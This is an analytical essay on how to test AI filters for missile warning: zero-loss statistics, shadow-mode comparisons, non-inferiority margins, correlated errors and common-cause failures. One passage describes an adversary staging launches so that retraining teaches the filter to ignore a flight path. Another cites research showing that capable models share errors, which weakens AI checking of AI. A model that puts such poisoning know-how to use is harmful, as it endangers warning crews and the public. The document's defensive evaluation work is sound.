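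Human review can add misses as well as remove false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates a centre that defends computer networks. Before any review, three layers of software detected 98.4% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 14.3% of harmless activity. The simulated analysts confirmed 90% of the real attacks they reviewed and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms. When they could review only 12% of alerts, the centre detected 97.1% of attacks and acted on false alarms in 12.6% of harmless cases. When they reviewed every alert, the false alarm rate fell to 0.7%, but detection fell to 88.5%.

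These results follow directly from the assumptions, since 90% of 98.4% is 88.5%, and nobody measured the analysts' 90%. Aljumaily and colleagues say that full review is not optimal for detection, but in their model every additional review lowers detection, so detection would be highest with no review. Some review is worthwhile only because it prevents false alarms.

The model also assumes that the centre acts automatically on alerts that nobody has reviewed. But in American missile warning, an operator has to review and release each report, so the crew's dismissal rate applies to every missile the software finds. If crews reject one real track in 100, the system cannot detect more than 99% of missiles, however good the software is.

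## What a side-by-side test can show

The most specific public claim that AI improves on existing missile warning software concerns a filter called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Kane, in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, compares it to a spam filter. Anita McCorvey leads the Space Systems Command office that maintains the warning satellites, and she and her team proposed the filter in a 2022 competition for quick improvements. They won $3 million towards a budget of $5.4 million, and Northrop Grumman took on the software. The Space Force expected new satellites and conflicts abroad to produce more tracks by 2026, and it wanted crews to spend less time on false ones.

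The filter judges in real time whether a track is real, using dozens of features such as motion, speed and altitude. Its developers drew on logs of past operations. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event.

Kane's announcement of the prize already gave the 80% figure, so the study came before the funded development and describes a prototype. The figure may also cover only part of what crews see. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* applies it to tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, but the system also has sensors in highly elliptical orbits.

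It isn't clear that the filter discards anything. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators", whereas Northrop describes a filter that only flags doubtful tracks. If Northrop is right, the 80% is the share of false tracks that the filter flags. The number of missed missiles would then depend on how many real tracks it flags and how often crews dismiss a flagged track.

It is also unclear whether crews use the filter today. The Space Force planned to accept it for operations by the end of March 2025 but does not seem to have announced doing so. Space Systems Command did not mention the filter later that year when it announced FORGE, processing software from a different company, SciTec.

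### Zero losses out of how many?

The value of a perfect score on real events depends on how many real events the study contained, and the Space Force has not published that number. If the 100,000 tracks matched the Space Force's operational ratio of 1,200 false alarms per real event, only about 83 were real.

A tester who sees no losses among *n* real tracks can be 95% confident that the true loss rate is below about 3/*n*, by the formula used earlier for accident-free years. With 83 real tracks the limit is 3.6%, or about one missile in 28. The limit would fall quickly if a larger share of the study's tracks were real.

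| Real tracks among the 100,000 | Highest loss rate compatible with zero losses |
|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Developers often add extra examples of a rare event to give the software enough to learn from, so the true number may well be above 83. Without the true number, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the study was strong evidence or almost none.

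*A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021) describes a similar filter that astronomers built. It cut the false "tracklets" people had to review each night by about 90%, but it also rejected 0.4% of the real objects. A missile filter with that loss rate would have a 72% chance of keeping all of 83 real tracks. The asteroid filter also did badly on types of image missing from its training data, and the astronomers began adding those types after they had put it into use.

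The 3/*n* limit holds only if the study tested the filter on tracks outside its training data. Software can memorise its training examples, so a perfect score on those would be weak evidence of how it would handle the next launch.

The developers may also have chosen the filter's threshold after looking at the scores. They could have found the lowest-scoring real track, put the threshold just below it and reported zero losses. Even a poor filter can achieve zero losses this way, although it would remove fewer false tracks. The 3/*n* limit still holds if they adjusted only the threshold, but the next real track is as likely as any of the 83 to score lowest, so such a filter would lose one missile in 84 on average.

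Real launches also come in bursts. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of a missile warning officer, reports that more than 150 missiles flew towards Israel within hours in April 2024, and that Iran launched nearly 200 more that October. At the rate implied by the Space Force's ratio, that many launches would take more than five years. But missiles of a few types, fired from the same region on the same night, tend to look alike in satellite data. If the filter keeps one, it will probably keep the others, so 150 missiles in one attack provide much less evidence than 150 unrelated launches.

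### Days for false alarms, years for misses

A tester can measure the drop in false tracks quickly because there are so many of them. At 6,500 tracks a month, one day supplies about 217, enough to estimate an 80% reduction to within about five percentage points. A month of data narrows the margin to about one point. A full year of testing would still be useful because fires and the angle of the sun change with the seasons.

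Measuring how often the filter misses real missiles takes far longer. To show a loss rate below 1 in 1,000, the filter has to keep about 3,000 real tracks without losing any. Collecting that many tracks would take about 46 years at the rate the Space Force's ratio implies, or about eight months at 360 launches a month, the low end of the range derived from Hayes.

A filter that loses 1 in 3,000 real tracks is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of passing this test by getting through 3,000 real tracks without a loss. If it loses one, the tester needs about 4,700 tracks in total to support the same claim.

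The Defense Innovation Unit's request for fusion software has the same imbalance. Engineers can check the software's delay against the five-second limit in an afternoon and its false alarms in a few days. But a short demonstration would probably include too few real launches to show whether the software misses more missiles, so a bidder could win on the measures that are easy to test.

Testing on recorded data, as the Air Force did with ground software in 2016, could shorten the wait. The Air Force accepted the first SBIRS satellite in geosynchronous orbit in May 2013. At the low rate, an archive from then until now would hold about 870 real events, enough to show a loss rate below about 1 in 290. But the developers must not have access to the archive. If they retrain the filter each time it fails on the same recordings, it will eventually pass by fitting them.

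Testers could instead wait for new launches, but the rest of the system is due to change in the meantime. Sodders reports in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE should support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which handles the main warning mission, by early 2027. Evidence that a filter works with the current tracking software may not apply to new software, which could form different tracks from the same signals.

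### Two systems, the same events

Shadow mode gives a paired comparison, in which both systems observe the same missiles in the same weather and from the same angles. If the tester instead compared this year's results from the new system with last year's from the old one, an easier set of launches could make the new system look better.

The Air Force's 2016 test came close to this arrangement, but DOT&E's *SBIRS HIGH* reports that it coincided with a trial period of operational use. SpaceWar reports a similar trial of the FORGE framework on real events alongside legacy systems. Strict shadow mode would be more cautious, since nobody would act on the new software's output.

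A paired test on 1,000 real launches might produce these invented results.

| | New system detects | New system misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system detects** | 985 | 4 |
| **Old system misses** | 8 | 3 |

In a test of 1,000 launches, the old system missed 11 missiles and the new one missed seven. Both detected 985 and both missed three, so only the other 12 launches help show which system is better. The new system detected eight of those and the old one detected four. If the systems were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and the new system would detect eight or more about 19% of the time. This result would therefore not be enough to show that the new system was better.

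A tester using the paired design doesn't have to find every missile. Missiles that both systems miss may never be discovered, but they add equally to both miss counts and so don't change the difference between them. The design therefore suits the relative standard. It can't show whether a system meets a fixed limit on misses, because that requires knowing the total number missed.

A tester still has to find out which disagreements were over real missiles. In shadow mode, the crew would work as usual and see every track. A filter that rejected 80% of 6,500 tracks a month would disagree with the old software 5,200 times, nearly always correctly. Any track that the filter rejected and the crew released would deserve immediate investigation. A real missile that both the filter and the crew rejected would be much harder to find.

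Testers also need to keep the test events away from the system's developers. DOT&E's *SBIRS*, from its fiscal 2019 report, notes that earlier testing by the contractor and the Air Force programme office supplied data for 74% of the operational test measures and saved an estimated 37 days. Sharing data like this is efficient for conventional software, but with machine learning the contractor could retrain the model on the shared events, which would then no longer be a fair test.

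### A filter can only tie or lose

A false-track filter cannot catch a real missile that the old software missed, so that cell of the table above has to be zero. Sodders writes that the new capability fits into the current system "without disruption to existing mission processing algorithms", so it works only on tracks that those algorithms have already formed. Whenever the two disagree about a real missile, the old software will have kept the track and the filter will have rejected it.

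The filter can at best match the old software on missed missiles. A claim that it "discards no real events" can be true while the whole system misses as many missiles as before. If the old software fails to form tracks for a new type of dim missile, the filter could run for years with a perfect record.

A replacement for the tracking software itself could be right in some cases where it disagrees with the old system. The tester would need to focus on the detections that only the new system makes and check them against another source. If the old system's output defined which events were real, every missile that only the new system found would count as a false alarm.

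### Who decided which tracks were real?

A tester needs each track labeled real or false, and the study's labels may have come from the same operational logs that informed the algorithms. If so, "without discarding any real-world events" means the filter kept every track the logs listed as real.

Suppose 100 past tracks came from missiles, and crews correctly accepted 98 and wrongly rejected two. The logs list 98 real events. A filter that learns to imitate the crews will keep the 98 and reject the same two, and the test will record no missed missiles. A better filter that keeps all 100 will also have no recorded misses, but the test will count the two extra missiles as false tracks and score it slightly worse.

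The logs may be better than the crews' first judgements, because the Missile Warning Center reviews theatre reports using "all available information", according to the 2011 instruction that Hayes quotes. That helps with the tracks that crews reported. But a track that no operator released would probably never reach the centre, and any missed missile would be among those tracks.

*Machine Learning Based Real Bogus System for HSC-SSP Moving Object Detecting Pipeline* (2017), from another asteroid project, describes a filter that learned what false detections look like from warning flags set by the existing image software. Its examples of real objects came from stationary sources such as stars, which can be confirmed because they reappear in the same place. American test launches provide similar confirmed examples for missile warning, because the tester knows what flew. In a test on 600,000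 detections, the filter rejected more than 240,000, at least twice as many as the flags alone. This shows that the filter was stricter than the flags, but someone has to check the extra rejections by other means to learn whether they were correct.

Reviewers can check missile tracks against radar, intelligence about launches and reports of impacts. They could judge every track on which the systems disagreed, along with a random sample of those that both rejected, without knowing how each system had classified them. The random sample would have to be large. If one rejected track in 10,000 were a missile, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none.

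A test made up of old launches would not show how the filter handles new missiles. Northrop's John Stengel told Defense News that as countries change their missiles, the company would have to add the new ones to the training data. Until then, the filter would classify a new missile by its resemblance to old ones. Each addition also produces a new version of the filter, and testers would have to rerun all the earlier events on it in case it had become worse at recognising them.

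### No worse than what?

The tester has to set the non-inferiority margin before seeing the results. In the invented comparison of 1,000 launches, the new system's miss rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than the old system's. But the systems disagreed on so few launches that, at 95% confidence, the new system's miss rate could still be up to about 0.17 points higher. On the same data, the new system would pass with a margin of 0.5 points and fail with a margin of 0.1.

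The margin should depend on how much extra harm people will accept. At 360 launches a month, half a percentage point allows almost two more missed missiles every month. At five launches a month, it allows about one more every three years. In a strategic attack with 1,000 warheads on separate missiles, it would allow five more to go unreported, which would hardly matter to a president who had been told about the rest. In an attack with a single missile, it could raise the chance of no warning at all by half a point.

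Drug researchers have identified another weakness of these tests. When a good treatment already exists, they often compare a new drug with the old one, because it would be wrong to leave patients untreated. If both groups do equally well, both drugs may have worked, or neither may have. Established antidepressants, for example, quite often fail to beat a placebo in individual trials. A useful trial must be able to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one, which regulators call assay sensitivity. The margin by which the new drug is allowed to trail the old one must also be smaller than the old drug's advantage over a placebo, or a drug that does nothing could pass.

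A side-by-side test may not distinguish a good missile warning system from a bad one if it is too easy or too hard. Nearly any detector will score perfectly when every launch is a bright ballistic missile in clear view. If every target is a hypersonic weapon that neither system can follow, both will miss them all and tie. In either case, "no worse than the old system" means little unless the tester knows how well the old system performs under those conditions.

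A tester could run a third system in shadow mode, a copy of the old software made deliberately less sensitive. This copy would take the place of a placebo group, since warning crews can't go without a detector. If the test can't distinguish the weakened copy from the original, it can't show that the AI is as good as the original either.

Drug researchers worry that an old drug may no longer work as well as it did in earlier trials, for instance because bacteria have become resistant. Comparisons of missile-warning systems can become outdated in a similar way as satellites change. DOT&E's *SBIRS*, part of its fiscal 2013 report, found that the scanner on the first geosynchronous SBIRS satellite was "at least as capable as legacy DSP sensors". The Space Force has since retired the Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, so the finding compares the scanner with sensors that no longer contribute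 to the warning system.

DOT&E also wrote that adding the satellite did not degrade overall mission performance, but it published no margin for either finding. At the two recent launch rates used above, the 15-day test would have included either two to three real launches or about 180, plus any simulated ones the testers added.

Engineers can confirm some of the improvements without observing a launch. The new scanner looked at a given place twice as often as the old ones, giving the software more points along a missile's powered flight and so more confidence about its type. But developers have to learn from examples how often a trained machine-learning filter rejects a missile.

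### Other results on infrared data

The few other published comparisons on infrared data omit information a warning crew would need. In *Using AI to Aid GEOINT Analysis*, Clark reports that a neural network at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, an Air Force intelligence unit, cut false alarms by 31% and raised the share of alarms that were real (the "positive predictive value") by more than 15%. Clark gives no rate for missed detections, and the work was still at the research stage.

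A 31% cut in false alarms and a 15% relative increase in predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, don't show whether the network kept the real detections. If about 58% of the original alarms were real and the network kept them all, removing 31% of the false ones would raise the predictive value to about 67%, a relative increase of 15%. But if real alarms were very rare, as they are in missile warning, the same two figures would mean that the network had discarded about a fifth of the real detections.

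*Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Rahman, 2025) uses a simulation to compare missile defence systems with and without AI. It concludes that AI significantly outperforms traditional systems on false positives, speed of detection and interceptions. But the simulation's error rates, which Rahman assumed, don't fit that conclusion. Both are higher for the AI than for the traditional system, at 0.5 against 0.15 for false positives and 0.2 against 0.10 for false negatives.

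*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* reports a more relevant study, in which six Space Force satellite operators used the researchers' software in a live scenario with simulated data. The operators and the software together characterised the data more accurately than the software alone. The operators also found it more usable than their current systems, though that is a separate question from accuracy. Measuring what the AI added would have required the same operators to work through equivalent data with their current software.

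## Whether AI errors differ in kind from legacy and human errors

A side-by-side test counts errors, but two systems with the same error rate may not be equally dangerous, because the errors of one may be easier to catch. People often say that AI mistakes differ in kind from those of older software and of human beings. If that is true, safeguards designed around the old mistakes might miss the new ones. "Different in kind" could mean any of these claims:

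- AI fails on different cases from the ones that people or legacy software get wrong.
- It fails without signs that a crew would recognise.
- Its errors repeat across every copy.
- An adversary can provoke its errors.
- Its confidence does not fall when it is wrong.

Legacy software is also automated, so some of these complaints may apply to automation in general. They count against adding AI only where they apply more to AI than to the software already in place.

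### Do people and software fail on the same cases?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure called error consistency. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time will match, both right or both wrong, on 82% of items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match on 88%, which is a third of the way from 82% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.33. A score of zero means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and a score of one means they get exactly the same items wrong.

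Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 neural networks on altered photographs. In one set, each object had the surface texture of a different object. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. On these images, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. The networks' errors were much more similar to one another. On line drawings, error consistency between two networks with quite different designs was 0.793.

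*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that part of the gap between people and networks comes from differences in accuracy. If a person gets 10 items in 100 wrong and the software gets only one of those 10 wrong, their error consistency is only about 0.17. More generally, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people necessarily falls towards zero as its accuracy nears 100%. A very good missile filter would therefore look unlike its crew on this measure, even if the crew also made its few mistakes.

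*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) added margins of error to an earlier comparison of 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of distorted image. People still erred more like each other than like the networks, although many of the reported differences between networks could have been due to chance. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorted the same images by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy, and found that no model was nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other. Under heavy blur or noise, one older type of network had almost zero error consistency with people.

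The newest models come closer to people on some tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on recognising objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the people, and four of those were as consistent with people as people were with each other. The other 30 typically reached 78% of that level. These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who tested older models on many kinds of distortion. The test used only 80 silhouettes, and silhouettes were the set on which Geirhos and colleagues had found people and networks most alike.

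None of these experiments used infrared data, and a filter that scores a track's speed and altitude has little in common with software that names animals in photographs. There is also no public figure for how often legacy warning software and its crews err on the same tracks. The evidence supports the claim that machines and people fail on different cases, but that was probably true of missile warning before AI, because a rule that compares brightness with a threshold probably doesn't fail where a person would either.

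Klein and colleagues recommend measuring it over at least 1,000 trials at an accuracy of around 75%, because the measure becomes unreliable when errors are rare. A warning centre would therefore need a special test with at least 1,000 tracks, hard enough for the crew to get about a quarter of them wrong.

### Would a crew notice?

Many safeguards depend on knowing how people make mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the example of casinos, which rotate dealers because people make errors when they do one task for too long. Warning crews have a similar, informal sense of what a faulty display looks like. The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 show how much that sense could help with older machines.

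The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to the president, traced three false warnings in two weeks to one device that combined streams of messages. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and operators recognised it at once as an anomaly. The one on 3 June lasted about 30 minutes. According to The Black Vault's *false nuclear attack warning june 3 1980*, a web page about declassified records, the screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, which made operators suspect a fault. The page is a weak source, but its account fits a circuit that was inserting random digits.

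The false data in November 1979 looked like an attack because someone had created it to simulate one for a test. Officers could not have recognized it as false from the screen, so they had to check with the sensor sites. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how the false warnings of these two years led American bomber and missile forces and the emergency airborne command post to take alert actions. After the November incident, the Soviet leadership complained to Washington of the "extreme danger" of such errors.

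Legacy systems could also fail without recognisable signs, but AI might make such failures more common, particularly when it processes a faulty device's output before the crew sees it. Fusion software might have averaged the random digits of June 1980 into a steady, believable missile count, removing the inconsistency that made operators suspicious.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) examines how people react to AI errors they can see. In the study, 33 people viewed 48 short sequences of images from railway tracks and rated the AI from 0 to 100. Red highlights marked the people whom the AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand.

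| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Highlighted everyone | 95.0 |
| Missed people who were hard to see | 66.2 |
| Missed people in plain view | 53.9 |

People rated the AI lower for a baffling miss than for an understandable one, but most of the drop came from missing anyone at all. Missing someone hard to see lowered the AI's rating by 28.8 points, and missing someone in plain view lowered it by only 12.3 more. The missed person's position mattered most. When the missed people were hard to see, the average rating was 36.3 if they were on the tracks just ahead of the train and 81.9 if they were far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger.

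Officials who judged a warning filter by impression might likewise condemn it for missing one missile aimed at a base and forgive it for missing ten test launches. The experiment can't show whether a crew would notice a miss, because participants could always compare the highlighted image with the original, and a crew whose filter discards tracks can't make that comparison.

### The same mistake in every copy

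Every copy of a program gives the same answer to the same input, so a flaw in the software affects every site that runs it. This applies to legacy software as much as to AI. Two officers looking at the same track, however, may disagree.

A government could try to avoid the problem by buying a second program from a different company. That helps only if the two programs fail on different cases, and separately written programs often fail on the same ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification, for software that decides when to launch an interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the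 experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding tools and also found substantial shared failure.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better AI might therefore be less useful as a check on other AI.

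Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't necessarily remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. People make shared errors too, but perhaps fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

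These results come from language models, so the numbers don't apply to missile filters, but the cause might. Two companies building American missile filters would probably train them on the same government archive, with the same labels and the same missing missile types, since nobody else has many recorded launches.

Even models with nothing in common can fail together if they receive the same bad data. The test data of November 1979, for example, would have misled ten different programs as easily as one. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which discusses groups of AI systems that check each other's conclusions, counts different models as a single point of failure when they rely on the same evidence.

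### Decoys and other provoked errors

An enemy can try to fool any detector. A decoy rocket that burns like a missile will look like one to legacy software, AI and an officer, at least until a radar tracks it. The specific worry about learned software is that it may react to patterns that mean nothing to people. Geirhos and colleagues note that researchers discovered such weaknesses in image classifiers by testing them on unnatural images. These images include "adversarial examples", inputs that someone has altered to make the software fail.

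An attacker normally needs the software, or something close to it, to search for inputs that deceive it. The high error consistency between different networks suggests that a rival might be able to search with its own model instead. This is only a hint, because Geirhos and colleagues measured errors on images that were not designed to deceive. An attacker would also have to create the pattern with real heat sources, as seen from orbit, which is much harder than editing a picture.

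Instead of imitating a launch, an enemy facing a filter could try to make a real missile look like clutter, for example by launching beside a large fire and hoping that the filter dismisses the track. Thresholds and hand-written rules have similar gaps, which a spy who obtained the thresholds or rules could exploit.

Retraining creates a weakness that fixed rules do not have. If engineers regularly retrain the software on recent events, an enemy could spend a year staging harmless launches with an unusual flight path. The crew would correctly label them harmless, and the next version of the software might learn to ignore that path. People can become complacent in the same way, but officers can ask why a country keeps launching on such an odd path.

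### Confidence when the software is wrong

Schneier and Sanders write in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that language models are just as confident when they are wrong, whereas a person who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know" to a calculus question. They also say that AI mistakes come at seemingly random times, without clustering around particular topics. They argue for these differences rather than measure them, and research on shared errors casts some doubt on the claim about clustering. If models erred at random, they wouldn't so often get the same questions wrong in the same way.

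Overconfidence matters for missile warning because the Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts to carry confidence scores, and a score can mislead even when the software has learned its training examples perfectly. Suppose developers train a filter on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it gives a score of 99.9% to a track whose features are 1,200 times as common among missiles as among false tracks. In service, where the Space Force's ratio implies 1,200 false tracks for each real one, that track is as likely to be false as real. During a war with one missile for every ten false tracks, it would have a 99% chance of being real.

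Engineers can correct an AI system's confidence score if they know the current ratio of real to false tracks, but nobody knows that ratio when a war might be starting. A legacy detector with a fixed threshold has the same problem, though it doesn't show operators a probability, such as 99.9%, that could mislead them.

A tester can check the software's scores by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many in each group were real. About 90% of the tracks scored at 90% should have been missiles. Passing this test on familiar missiles doesn't show that the score would fall for an unfamiliar one, because the training data doesn't determine how the software scores missiles unlike those it was trained on.

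Legacy systems could also present errors without indicating doubt, as the NORAD displays did in November 1979 when they showed an attack that was not happening. A well-tested confidence score could be an improvement on a display that gives none.

### Sunlight, new missiles and software updates

Some of these complaints, such as repeated errors and unmarked failures, apply to nearly all automation. Others apply more to software that learns from examples. It is hard to predict what such software will do with something new, and an update can change behaviour that no engineer meant to change.

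A learned filter should be good at recognizing sunlight on clouds, which fooled the Soviet satellites that Petrov was monitoring. Such reflections are common and harmless, so developers have plenty of examples and can usually confirm what each one was. The filter may well do better than fixed rules. It could make more errors when the United States adds satellites in lower orbits, because they will record sunlight from angles that the existing examples don't cover. Xu and colleagues found that people's accuracy varied less than models' accuracy across different kinds of distortion.

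Both learned filters and legacy systems that compare signals with recorded signatures can fail on an unfamiliar missile. If the system uses a written rule, an engineer with an estimate of the missile's brightness and burn time can work out beforehand whether the rule would accept it. Checking a learned filter requires running it on a simulation of the missile, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation. A crew might still recognise a launch from a known test site if the filter lets them see it.

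Software updates caused trouble long before machine learning. After the false warning of 3 June 1980, programmers installed a change to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not immediately identify a similar error three days later, according to the Secretary of Defense's memorandum. In a 1981 report, GAO described further changes to message formats and error checking that should prevent such alerts. GAO (1985) told Congress that a faulty chip and lax test procedures had caused the false warnings. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of the same testimony, adds that false events had not stopped.

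In June 1980 the programmers knew which lines of code they had changed, but retraining can alter millions of numbers in a model at once, so testers have to repeat the old tests on each new version. Repeated testing makes the lesson of November 1979, when a test caused the false alarm, more relevant to AI. A warning centre that replays simulated attacks for a new version every few months has many more chances to let test data into the live system than one that updates its software every few years.

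### Two channels and one shared fault

Strategic warning requires two physically different sensors, but they protect against false alarms only if they don't fail together. When one fault defeats several supposedly separate safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Even a rare one matters because it can be far more likely than independent failures happening at the same time.

Suppose a satellite channel and a radar channel each give a false warning on 1 day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both give a false warning on the same day 1 time in a million. If a shared fault also makes both give a false warning on 1 day in 100,000, the chance of a double false warning rises to about 11 in a million. Each channel's own rate rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.01 in 1,000, so a tester who examined the channels separately would hardly notice the change.

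A lower error rate need not mean a lower risk. Suppose two independent warning channels each give a false warning on 1 day in 1,000, so both do so on the same day about 1 day in a million. AI then halves each channel's rate to 1 day in 2,000. If the channels were still independent, both would give false warnings on only 1 day in 4 million. But if both use the same AI, and a shared fault causes false warnings in both on 1 day in 100,000, the total is about 10 days in a million, ten times the original rate.

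To break even, the shared fault would have to occur on no more than about 1 day in 1.3 million. Showing this from the record would take some four million days, or 11,000 years, without a joint failure. Measuring error consistency wouldn't help, because the original channels with the shared fault would score only about 0.01, and Klein and colleagues calculate that even 400 trials leave an uncertainty of about 0.2. An event tree that treats its steps as independent would also leave out the shared fault.

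A weak point in the argument is its assumption that the legacy channels share no faults. In the alerts of 1979 and 1980, single faults put false data in front of several command posts at once. If the legacy system had the same shared fault on 1 day in 100,000, its total would be 11 days in a million, and the AI that halved the other errors would bring it down to about 10, making AI slightly safer.

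We can't tell from the arithmetic which system is riskier without an estimate of each one's shared faults. Those faults could arise in fusion software, which takes data from both sensors, or from using one filter or one set of training labels for both channels. A separate filter for each channel, built by different developers with different data, would preserve more of the sensors' independence.

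### Differing errors as a cross-check

The differences that make AI errors hard to foresee can also be useful if one system checks the other. Suppose two judges each sort the same 1,000 tracks into missiles and non-missiles, and each gets 100 wrong. The number they both get wrong depends on their error consistency. The table applies figures from Geirhos and colleagues, which come from images rather than tracks.

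| Pair of judges | Error consistency | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 10 | 180 |
| Person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 16 | 168 |
| Two people | 0.331 | 40 | 120 |
| The two most similar networks | 0.793 | 81 | 37 |

When only one of two judges is wrong, their disagreement is a reason to look again, but when both are wrong they agree and the error goes unnoticed. On these figures, a person working with a classifier would let through 16 errors, and two people would let through 40. An AI that makes different errors from a person could therefore be a better second opinion than another officer, even if it were no more accurate.

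Xu and colleagues argue that a model which errs as people do is more predictable, but a model that made exactly the same errors as the crew would catch none of the crew's mistakes. A government may want software that acts alone to err predictably, and software that checks a person to make different errors from that person.

The benefit also depends on the crew and the AI judging independently. Klein and colleagues prove that if two equally accurate judges answer independently except when one copies the other, their error consistency equals the share of answers copied. A crew with automation bias copies the AI in this way. If it accepted the AI's answer unchecked on a third of the tracks, the pair would do no better than two people. To avoid this, the crew could record its own judgement before seeing the AI's, although there may be no time in a theatre attack.

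The effect of differing errors also depends on how the answers are combined. If both judges have to agree before a report goes out, differing errors reduce false reports but increase misses. Out of 1,000 real missiles, with each judge missing 100, the person and ResNet-50 would together fail to report 184, and the two similar networks only 118. If either judge can trigger a report, differing errors reduce misses but increase false reports. Sending disagreements for a closer look avoids choosing between the two rules but takes time.

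Designers of self-driving vehicles face a similar problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) combines learned perception software with a separate safety layer. It proves that the layer can use some of the software's output and still protect against the software's failures, but only if a condition of independence is met. In June 1980, the displays fed directly by the sensors met a condition like this. They showed no attack because their data had not passed through the faulty device.
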